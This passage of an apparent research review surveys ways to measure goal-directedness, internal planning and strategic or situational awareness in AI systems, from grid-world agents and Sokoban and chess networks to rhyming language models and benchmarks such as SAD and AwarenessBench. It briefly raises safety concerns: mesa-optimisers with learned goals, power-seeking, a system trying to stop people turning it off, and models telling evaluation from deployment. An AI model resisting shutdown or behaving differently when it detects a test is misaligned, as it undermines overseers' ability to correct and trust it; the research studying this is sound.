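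Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. Their devices react only to the type of square in front of them and their own last move, which allows about 280 trillion possible rules. Each agent's goal is to reach one of the balloons. It usually takes one of the best steps towards that balloon and otherwise errs at random, and the calculation averages over all error rates.

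| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | almost 0% |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 99.9% |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | almost 100% |
| Heading for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | almost 100% |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 8% |

The middle columns give the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so a lower figure means a better explanation. For the straight path, the difference of 6.85 means an agent is about 940 times as likely as a device.

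The results depend on what the two families contain. The result for switching balloons comes from a version that lets agents change goals. Without that option, the agent figure was 92.1, worse than the device figure of 64.5, so the same path would have been classified as a device's. A triangle that turned at every wall was also classified as a device. "It wants to avoid walls" describes the triangle fairly well, but the only goals available were balloons. Random movement was rated 92% device mainly because the calculation has no third option.

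### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. MEG's baseline is therefore chance instead of a model of the system as a device.

The goal takes the form of a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The system may pursue it well or badly, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success that is possible. For each level, they take the policy that achieves it while behaving as randomly as it can. This "maximum entropy" policy assumes nothing about the system beyond the goal and the level of success. When the system can see the full state *s* of its environment, the policy has the form

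π_β(*a* | *s*) = exp(β *Q*_β(*s*, *a*)) / Σ*ₐ′* exp(β *Q*_β(*s*, *a*′)).

*Q*_β(*s*, *a*) is a value for action *a* that allows for equally imperfect choices later on. The number β expresses how rational the policy is. At 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it almost always takes the best action. With *n* actions available at each step, the score of a system with policy π is

MEG(π) = max_β E_π [ Σ*ₜ* ( log π_β(*aₜ* | *sₜ*) − log(1/*n*) ) ].

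In the simplest case, a system chooses once between two actions, and one of them reaches the goal. If it always takes that action, the best model predicts it with certainty, and the score is log₂ 1 − log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit. If it does so 80% of the time, the best model also says 80%, which gives

0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.28 bits.

A model that assigned a 90% probability to the system reaching the goal would be overconfident and gain only 0.21 bits. A system that reaches the goal half the time scores 0, because no model predicts it better than a coin toss.

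These figures agree with MacDermott and colleagues' example of a mouse choosing between left and right to find cheese. Using natural logarithms, MacDermott and colleagues give 0.69 for a mouse that always finds the cheese and 0.19 (0.193 to three decimal places) for one that finds it 80% of the time. Dividing by ln 2 ≈ 0.693 converts these values to 1 bit and 0.28 bits.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that giving worse-than-random performance a negative score would fix this. A thermostat that always heats a cold room also gets the maximum score, because MEG does not compare the goal with a simple reflex as an explanation of the behavior. The maximum score also grows with the number of decisions. Twenty choices among four actions allow up to 40 bits, so raw scores from tasks of different lengths are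 not comparable.

For a known goal, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with some value of β.
2. Work backwards from the last step to find the model policy for that β.
3. Compare the average utility of the real system with that of the model policy.
4. Raise β if the real system does better, lower it if it does worse, and repeat until the two match.

The accuracy of the prediction has a single peak in β, so this procedure approaches the true score.

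Often the system's goal is unknown. For example, a researcher may suspect that a recommender system is trying to change its users' preferences but not know in which direction. In such cases, the algorithm adjusts the utility function as well as β and returns the highest score it finds. If the utility function is a neural network, the algorithm may not find the best one, so the result is only a lower bound on the maximum score.

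The researcher must still choose which outcomes the utility function may depend on. If these include the system's own actions, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score, because a utility function can reward whatever the system does. MacDermott and colleagues say that researchers would therefore learn little by measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes.

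They also prove that if a system can affect an outcome only through some earlier state, it is at least as goal-directed towards the earlier state as towards the outcome. A goal for next week should therefore already show up in how the system influences tomorrow. But a high score for an intermediate state, such as holding many resources, doesn't show whether the system pursues that state for its own sake.

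MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid with a goal in one corner, a cliff along the top row and a wind that sometimes pushes the player towards the cliff. They enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored the best policy for each version.

| Goal squares | MEG for the actual goal | MEG with the goal unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
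| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

These scores use natural logarithms. The score for the actual goal mostly fell as the goal became easier, because more policies succeed at an easy task, so success is weaker evidence of trying. When the goal was unknown, the score stayed high because the policies always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts this well. With one goal square, the utility function found by the search scored lower than the actual goal, so the search had apparently missed a better one.

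In another experiment, the policies took random actions at a set rate. At the lowest rate, 10%, MEG was only 2.4 for the actual goal but 26.1 with the goal unknown. This is probably because MEG's model policies seldom make serious mistakes, such as stepping off the cliff, while the tested policies made mistakes at random, however serious. Orseau and colleagues' agents also make mistakes at random, so their method would probably have rated the same behaviour as clearly agent-like.

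Solving for the model policies may be impractical in large environments. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) suggests instead training a classifier to distinguish randomly generated policies from policies that are near-optimal for an invented reward function. If the classifier gives a new policy a 90% chance of being the second kind, the policy's goal-directedness is 0.9/0.1 = 9. In small artificial environments, policies with higher scores tended to stay put less and to keep more states within reach, which earlier work had linked to power-seeking.

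Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, giving it feedback on either one token per text or every token. A classifier could distinguish the two versions by their internal activations, even on a second dataset. However, nobody has shown that feedback on fewer tokens makes a language model more goal-directed.

### Separating effort from ability

A system may fail at a goal because it cannot do better or because it does not use the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to isolate the second cause. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

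GD = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*_c − *R*₀).

*R* is the model's average result, *R*₀ is the result of acting at random, and *R*_c is the result expected if the model made full use of its abilities. The formula resembles Gato's expert-normalised score, but it compares the model with its own potential instead of with an expert. Suppose random choices produce towers averaging 15.0 cm, the model's abilities should allow 16.8 cm, and its towers average 16.2 cm. Then GD = (16.2 − 15.0)/(16.8 − 15.0) = 1.2/1.8 ≈ 67%. A weak model can score 100% by doing as well as its abilities allow.

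The team gave language models four tasks with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall:

- **Information gathering.** Build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model can measure blocks as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of about 10%.
- **Cognitive effort.** Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible.
- **Plan and execute.** Solve the same problem and build the towers step by step. A fifth of the actions turn into random ones, and a fifth of the status updates include an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
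- **Combined.** Do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

To find *R*_c, the researchers tested each necessary ability separately. For information gathering, they asked the model to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts in which they added errors of this size to the true heights and picked the two blocks that looked tallest. For the other tasks, they also tested how well the model could list the possible arrangements, evaluate them, choose among them and build them.

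Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025 and found that most were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their small shortfalls on the information-gathering and combined tasks could be due to chance.

Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking any. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement but did no better than the other models on the plan-and-execute task, which lowered their goal-directedness scores.

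The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. They also ranked similarly, with some exceptions among the Gemini models, on how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling. This suggests that the measure captures something fairly stable about a model. Prompting Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its information gathering, while telling it that its answer didn't matter made its information gathering worse. Even with encouragement, the model did not reach the level its abilities predicted.

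Long conversations could also cause a shortfall by confusing the models. The researchers checked this by leading the Gemini models through the steps one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, so length was not the main cause. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in some conditions.

Lack of planning is harder to rule out, because a model may have each ability and still not see how to combine them. In the transcripts, the models nearly always had the right approach, but on three of the tasks they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. The measure can also miss low effort. If a model is just as careless when the researchers test its abilities separately, *R*_c will be too low and its goal-directedness will look high.

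Everitt and colleagues measure only the pursuit of the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may be following its training to keep answers short, which is a different goal. The results provide little evidence about the models of 2026. The team tried models that reason at length before answering, but left them out because these models often invented the environment's replies.

### Combining behaviour with internal maps

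A system that acts on a mistaken picture of its surroundings may look aimless when it isn't. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. The model, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-20B, navigated grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, ranging from open spaces to mazes. It saw the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time.

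The share of optimal steps fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% with no obstacles to 67% in full mazes. The researchers then reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, or swapped the start and the goal, which doesn't make them harder. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to performance, so the model was evidently not relying on habits such as always moving right.

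The model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run where a locked door blocked the way. But when there was a key and no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal steps were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. If so, this association sometimes overrode the goal in the prompt.

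To find out what the model represented, the team trained probes, small models that read information from a network's internal activations. One probe correctly labelled about 70% of squares as wall, open space, model or goal. Its best estimates of the model's and goal's positions were off by less than two squares on average, but it located walls less reliably. On grids where this probe labelled 76% of squares correctly, a simpler, linear probe labelled only 39% correctly.

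Arghal and colleagues then checked the model's steps against the map the probe had recovered. On average, 58% of the steps that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the recovered map. They conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. On an open grid, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so some wrong steps will fit an inaccurate map by chance. Overall, the model's steps also fit the recovered map less well than the real grid, with about 83% optimal on the map and 87% on the grid. The fit improved when the researchers allowed several possible locations for the model and the goal, but each extra location also means that more steps can count as optimal.

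Another probe predicted the model's next ten steps. Its accuracy on the next step was 41.5% before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before reasoning, it predicted the first five steps all correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. These results do not establish that the model had worked out a route, because a probe that detected only the rough direction of the goal would also beat random guessing.

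The researchers also altered the activations to test whether this changed the model's actions. It did only when they altered every layer at once, either at the tokens describing the grid or at the token just before the action. Altering single layers at the positions where the probes had read the map had no effect. The map is present in the activations, but the study does not show that the model uses it in the form the probes recovered. Researchers have run similar tests on networks that play board games.

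The study is limited to grids that the model can see in full. When the team hid most of the grid until the model had explored it, GPT-OSS-20B and the stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking both retraced their steps and headed for known dead ends, which made it hard to distinguish poor ability from weak pursuit of the goal.

### The observer's choices

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In their view, a score only shows how well a system fits a formal model that an observer has chosen.

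Their most persuasive argument is about how specifically to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or any food, and it may want it now or for later. All these goals would lead to the same run. CliffWorld has a similar ambiguity. The best policy for the four-square goal scored 18.9 for that goal, but 35.4 for a utility function the algorithm had found itself.

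Defenders can reply that such goals imply different behaviour in other situations. If researchers blocked the nearest goal squares, a policy that pursued the whole region would head for the remaining ones. Further tests can rule out many descriptions, though never all. These tests also have to cover situations beyond those used to calculate the score, and MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a system's MEG can change with its situation.

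Goal-directedness is harder to measure when other agents are involved. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for cheese. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on how the other reasons, and exact calculations quickly become unmanageable. A researcher can avoid these calculations by fixing the other player's policy and treating it as part of the environment, but the score then applies only to that opponent, much as an Elo rating depends on the pool of players.

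Some of their counterexamples are less convincing. They argue that if there is no cheese, wandering at random is as good as any other strategy, so every mouse counts as pursuing cheese. But MEG sensibly gives every such mouse a score of 0. It also gives 0 to a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, because all policies then have the same expected utility.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a network avoids the problem, because different networks can implement the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, and a classifier that saw only the weights could not identify which task a network had learned. This shows that comparing weights across networks is hard, but it does not rule out reading activations within one network, as Arghal and colleagues did. Even so, finding the goal square in a network's activations does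 not show that the network aims to reach it.

The two sides disagree less than the title suggests. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures may be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings, although they would rather study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations with many agents. Orseau and colleagues called their definition relative from the start. But once the observer has chosen the balloons as possible goals, those goals are a poor explanation for running in circles, whoever does the calculation.

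### Applying the measures to Gato and Cicero

Each measure needs different data, and some would suit Gato and Cicero better than others.

| Measure | Data needed | Gato | Cicero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and devices | Recorded observations and actions; the best actions for each possible goal | Practical in small grid tasks such as BabyAI | Difficult, because the best orders depend on six other players |
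| MEG | The system's action probabilities; an environment in which to run other policies | Practical in the same tasks, with approximations elsewhere | Possible with simulated opponents and a shortlist of orders |
| Capability-conditioned measure | Results on a whole task and on each of its steps alone | Possible only where Gato can already do the steps as separate tasks | Possible, since researchers can test its predictions, plans and messages separately |
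| Probes for internal maps | Activations, with a record of the true state of the environment | Possible with access to the network | Possible for its networks, while its planner's calculations are open to inspection |

For Gato, a high MEG score would be as ambiguous as its benchmark scores, because a system that accurately imitates goal-directed experts will also behave as if it pursued their goals. Researchers would need to change the layout or the goal in ways the training data did not cover, and check whether the goal still predicts Gato's actions. The utility function would also have to depend on the instruction, because Gato's goal changes with it.

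Cicero's goal is easier to specify, because its planner explicitly calculates an expected score. Its imitation policy would be a better baseline than random orders for measuring how much the goal of a high score helps predict Cicero's orders. A comparison with random orders would be too generous, because most random orders in Diplomacy are poor and a program that only imitated people would also beat them.

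To test whether Cicero's messages are goal-directed, researchers would have to choose a different outcome, such as whether the recipient changes its orders. Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded players' intended and final orders, which are part of the data needed. But MEG also requires knowing what would have happened if Cicero had sent other messages. Recorded games don't show that, so researchers would need new games against people or a reliable simulation of how people respond.

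## Looking for planning inside the network

A system can behave as if it had a plan without having made one. Researchers with access to a network's activations can look for the plan itself. They train a probe to predict a future move from the activations, then alter the activations so that the probe predicts a different move, and check whether the system's behaviour changes to match. The most detailed results come from the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, with others from chess and, since 2025, from language models that write rhyming verse.

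### Reading a plan, then changing it

The usual probe is linear. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for one possible answer, such as "the agent will leave this square upwards". If *h* is the list of activations and *p* the list of weights, the score is *h* · *p*, and the probe predicts the answer with the highest score. To change the prediction, researchers raise the score of a different answer. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, make the smallest change that brings the score up to a chosen level α:

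*h*′ = *h* + *p* × max(0, α − *h* · *p*) / (*p* · *p*).

Suppose there are only two activations, *h* = (1, 2), and the weights for "up" are *p* = (3, 4). The score is 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. To raise it to 36, the formula adds *p* once, which gives (4, 6) and a score of 12 + 24 = 36. If the network uses this information to choose its moves, the agent should now go up.

A successful probe alone is weak evidence of planning. The probe may be computing the likely move from a description of the board that any network would preserve. To check for this, researchers train another probe on the raw board or on a network with random weights and measure how much worse it does. The information may also be present in the network without affecting its behavior, which only an intervention can rule out.

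Interventions need controls too, because a large enough change will disrupt any network. So researchers also try changes of the same size in random directions, or in places where they don't expect to find the plan.

### Sokoban without a search module

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a network called DRC on 900,000 Sokoban levels with four boxes each. They gave it no search module and no model of the game. Its layers pass information between neighbouring squares. In the main version, three layers run three times before each move, and the network carries some of its activations over to the next move. It solved 99% of the ordinary test levels.

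The team judged planning by behaviour, expecting a planner to cope with new situations, learn from limited data and make good use of extra time. Performance fell by only 3.5% when they added boxes to the levels, up to seven. The agent solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels when they made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start, while a simpler recurrent network did not improve.

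Extra time would help a network that builds a plan step by step, but it might also help one that just needs several passes to carry information across the board. Behaviour alone therefore can't show whether the network is planning.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked inside a DRC network. They count a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it again, and from which direction. Another predicted whether a box would leave it, and in which direction. The smallest probes took as input only the 32 activations for one square and had 160 weights, so they had little capacity to compute a route themselves.

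These probes did far better than probes trained on the raw board. The raw-board probes also saw only a square or a small patch around it, so the comparison shows that the network had brought information to each square from elsewhere on the board. It does not show that the network used that information. When the predictions were drawn on the board, they usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, a route ran into an obstacle and then changed. The agent's plans became more accurate while it was made to stand still for five steps.

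For the interventions, Bush and colleagues designed 25 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 25 with a short and a long route for a box. Rotations and reflections turned each set into 200 levels. Without intervention, the agent chose the short route. The researchers added the probe's weights for "never" to the squares of the short route, and its weights for the correct direction to the start of the long route. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the procedure with random weights of similar size.

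| Altered layer | Agent's route: trained probe | Agent's route: random weights | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied between sets with a standard deviation of up to 38 percentage points. Perhaps almost any disturbance on the short route can sometimes push the agent onto the only alternative. The trained probes did better in every comparison, but the third layer gives by far the clearest evidence that the network uses its plans for the boxes. Bush and colleagues also found that the network began to form these plans at about the same stage of training as it began to benefit from extra time.

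### Accurate probes with little effect

Taufeeque and colleagues ran similar tests on a DRC network with 1.29 million parameters. They used a standard set of hard levels, which a player cannot solve by always taking the nearest gain, instead of specially designed ones. The table gives each probe's F1 score (an accuracy measure on which 100 is perfect) and the share of interventions that changed the agent's action as intended.

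| What the probe reads | F1 score | Successful interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will leave a square | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction in which the agent will leave a square | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next box the agent will move | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target the agent will fill | 54.3 | 4.6% |

Three of the four probes had almost no effect on the agent, although two of those three were fairly accurate. Someone who saw only the F1 scores would have greatly overestimated how much of this information the network acts on.

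The box probe is much stronger evidence. It predicted over 90% of box movements 50 steps before they happened. Its success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success in any of them. This test is more lenient, but it allows for the network seldom carrying out a change that would trap a box.

The team also found evidence that standing still helps because it gives the agent time to improve its plan. The agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. Most of these circles began in the first five steps of a level. The plan's F1 score improved by 0.96 points per step during the circles, compared with 0.60 at other times. When the researchers forced the agent to wait for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. The agent had apparently learned in training to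 delay until its plan was good enough.

Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from search, which generates several candidate plans, evaluates them and picks the best. They found strong evidence of plans but very little of search. In particular, they could not find a value for each plan anywhere in the activations.

### How the Sokoban network builds a route

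In a follow-up study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the plan without a probe by inspecting the network's 96 channels, each a grid of numbers that matches the board. In 59 of them, the "path channels", a high number on a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a certain direction.

When the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved dropped by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. Altering the channels that track the agent's own path redirected the agent in 53.2% of cases. Interventions using the older probe succeeded in only 20.7% of cases on the same lenient test, partly because the probe gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

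The network's weights show how a plan forms. Some weights mark the first steps next to boxes and targets. Others extend these routes square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles contribute negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it, so that another route can replace it. Where two routes leave the same square in different directions, the stronger suppresses the weaker. When the researchers removed the weights that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active.

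This comes close to search, because the network holds competing partial routes and settles on one. But it does not seem to compare the rewards the routes would bring. It tends to settle on a shorter route because that route connects a box to a target sooner.

The researchers also used their understanding of the mechanism to predict that strengthening the weights that extend routes would allow longer routes. When they multiplied those weights by 1.4, the network, which was trained only on 10-by-10 boards, could solve a 40-by-40 level. They found the same kinds of structure in four other networks they had trained independently. Together, these findings are strong evidence that a network can learn to plan, in Carlsmith's sense, without a search module. Its weights contain part of a model of how moves change the board, and it uses that model to choose what to do.

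Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. Safety researchers worry about such systems because the learned goal may differ from the intended one. Here the difference is harmless. The training reward includes a small penalty for every step, which the path channels do not represent. The label is more debatable than the mechanism because it relies on treating the numbers in the path channels as values, and the researchers say only that they are similar to values.

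### Look-ahead in Leela

Leela's policy network is much larger, with 109 million parameters in 15 layers. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, which Jenner and colleagues used to test whether it looks ahead. If it does, the square where a piece will land in a later move should matter more than other squares.

The researchers began with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning first move and a known best continuation. They discarded puzzles that a smaller version of Leela could solve, because simple rules of thumb might be enough to solve them. They also discarded those that Leela itself got wrong, because it might have been following a different line. About 22,500 remained. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to take it, and White moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. The rook move is the third move, counting each side's moves separately.

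For each puzzle, the team made a second position with one small change, such as an extra piece. They chose changes that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the smaller network's. They then used activation patching, which meant running Leela on the original position while replacing the activations of one square, in one layer, with those from the altered position.

In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. The square of the first move and the square the researchers altered also matter, as expected. Patching the most sensitive of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would turn 50% into about 37%.

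Jenner and colleagues also found a route the information takes. Attention heads copy information between squares, and one head in the twelfth layer often copies it from the third move's square to the first move's. Setting this single connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Removing all 4,095 of the head's other connections at once had a much smaller effect. A probe could identify the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

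The choice of puzzles affects how far these results generalise. In 83% of the chosen puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% of the original collection. The effects were weaker in puzzles without this pattern. The study also followed only the best line of play, so it could not show whether Leela compares alternatives.

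*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to longer and branching lines. The fifth move had a clear effect in many puzzles, and a probe could still read the seventh, though with low accuracy. The seventh move is the player's fourth, three of its own moves beyond the one it is choosing. The effect varied widely with the type of puzzle. The head in the twelfth layer mattered most when the opponent recaptured on the first move's square, and no single head mattered much when all three moves landed on different squares.

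Cruz then used 609 puzzles with an alternative line. Disturbing the squares of one line often led Leela to choose the other, which suggests that it considers more than one line. The role of the opponent's replies is less clear. Probes can read them, but patching their squares had no clear direct effect when the player's own moves did not also involve those squares. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies may be too obvious in these positions to need much processing.

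### Solutions that never reach the board

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found that Leela can represent a winning line and still play a different move. They worked out which move each layer would favour if the later layers contributed nothing. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not. Look-ahead tests on these puzzles gave similar results to tests on the puzzles Leela solved, though the effects were somewhat smaller. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

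Leela's later layers increasingly favour safe moves, but 87.3% of the solutions it missed involve a sacrifice. When the researchers altered the activations so that Leela put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had missed. They conclude that a learned preference for safety overrides the result of look-ahead.

That is probably part of the explanation, but the intervention is not very specific. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. It may therefore have made Leela more aggressive in general, which helps in puzzles full of sacrifices. More direct evidence that look-ahead had produced some of the lost solutions comes from missed puzzles in which patching had revealed look-ahead and the second-to-last layer still favoured the right move. Cutting the connection from the third move's square removed the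 right move from first place in 29.9% of them.

Even when there is evidence that a network looks ahead, the look-ahead may not determine its move, so someone rating the system can't treat a bad move as proof that the network failed to look ahead.

### Rhymes in language models

A language model writes one token at a time, so if it has planned how a line will end, the plan must be in its activations before it writes the ending. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for such plans in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. In one couplet, the first line ends in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit". Anthropic had guessed that the model wrote word by word without much forethought.

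The researchers broke the network's activity down into features, recurring patterns that each correspond to something recognisable, such as a word. Features for possible rhyme words became active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed those features and activated the ones for another word, the line ended differently. Making the same change at other positions had no effect.

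Planning a line means choosing the last word early and then choosing words that lead up to it. *What's the plan?* (2026) calls these forward and backward planning. Using simpler tools than Anthropic's, it reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Steering, which pushes a model's activations in a chosen direction, could change the rhyme the model produced or, in another task, its answer to a question.

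*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* applies a stricter test. A single representation must help cause both the planned word and the earlier words that make it fit. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" must first write "an" rather than "a". Some models passed this simple test, because removing the features for the planned word changed their output. In rhyming couplets, models often identified a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead.

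Planning seems to depend on model size. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) measured how soon a line departed from its original wording after researchers had steered its rhyme. The words before the rhyme changed more than they would under ordinary random sampling in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion. The larger models were apparently adjusting the rest of the line to suit the new ending.

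Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?* (2026), found weaker evidence of planning. They tested three families of open models at more than ten sizes. In all three families, probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the end of the first line, and more easily in larger models. They then replaced those activations with ones from a run with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B relied on these activations to produce its rhyme.

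The widespread steering effects in *What's the Plan?* may not contradict this, because the two papers intervene differently. Steering may push activations further than they would normally go, whereas *Where's the Plan?* replaces them with activations the model produced itself. A model could respond to a strong push at a place it does not usually depend on. If so, steering shows that researchers can control the rhyme from that place, but replacement is the better test of whether the model normally uses it to choose the rhyme.

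### Limits of the method

Researchers can train these probes because they know what a plan would look like. In Sokoban, each square has five possible labels, and the rest of the game shows which is correct. A chess puzzle comes with its best continuation, and a couplet has to end in a rhyme. Nobody has a comparable set of labels for a coding agent that may work for hours and change its approach several times. If a probe finds nothing in such an agent, researchers may have trained it to detect the wrong thing.

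The evidence also comes from a few networks in favourable conditions. Jenner and colleagues kept only about 2.5% of their puzzles, so their results don't show how often Leela looks ahead in an ordinary game. Most of the Sokoban evidence concerns one type of network, and Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

All of these methods require access to a network's weights and activations. Outside researchers can study open models this way, but only the developer, or people it gives access to, can study a proprietary one. The finding about Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, came from the company that built it.

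Planning inside these networks is also much more limited than the long-range plans that concern safety researchers. Fifty steps is a long way in Sokoban, but the agent sees the whole board and has four possible moves, and boxes move only when it pushes them. A language model planning a rhyme usually looks only a few words ahead. Language-model agents can write down long-range plans and reread them, so researchers would have to trace how a written plan affects actions many steps later. Even planning for short routes can be hard to trace. Arghal and colleagues found that changing single layers of their maze-solving model did not alter its steps.

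Sokoban would be the natural place to start with Gato, which was trained on the game. Researchers with access to Gato's weights could test whether it represents a whole route for a box or just the next push. If they found a representation of the route and could change Gato's moves by altering it, they would have evidence that Gato plans, at least in Sokoban.

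## Tests of strategic awareness

Proving that Gato plans in Sokoban would not show whether it understands anything about power. Strategic awareness is harder to test than agency or planning because its two parts require different evidence: an accurate model of what power would bring, and the use of that model in planning. A quiz can test only the first part. To test the second, researchers need a situation in which power would help the system. Because giving it real power would be irresponsible, they use games and simulations, which a capable system may recognise as such.

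Many of the existing tests measure a related property, situational awareness, which is a model's ability to access and apply knowledge of itself and its circumstances. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) divides it, as earlier work does, into self-knowledge, inferences about the situation, and actions that fit them. A model can do all of this without considering power, as when a chatbot works out that a user is reading on a phone and shortens its answers. But a system without situational awareness could hardly answer Carlsmith's question about what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off.

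### Knowledge tests

The best-known quiz is the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which Laine and colleagues published in 2024. It has seven task categories and over 13,000 questions, according to *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025). Models must report facts about themselves, recognise text they wrote, identify the context they are running in, and follow instructions that depend on self-knowledge (*The Self-Execution Benchmark*, 2025). One question asks the model which method it could actually use to persuade someone, replying thoughtfully to their messages or relying on charm, wit and beauty.

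*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reused three SAD tasks to test 18 newer models, up to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It compared the share of correct answers on each task with random guessing. On questions about what a model can and cannot do, like the one about persuasion, the models scored on average 62% higher than guessing would. If guessing gave 50%, for example, they would score 81%. Another task asks whether a text comes from training, evaluation or deployment (real use). This was the only one of 13 abilities on which the median model beat the engineers, PhD students and school students who took part. People are an odd baseline for this task, since it concerns how language models are trained and used.

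*AwarenessBench* also gives each model an overall "situational awareness" score. This score averages results from the task about training and deployment with results from tasks on causal reasoning, recognising misuse, and planning problems about blocks. A model could therefore score well with little awareness of its own situation.

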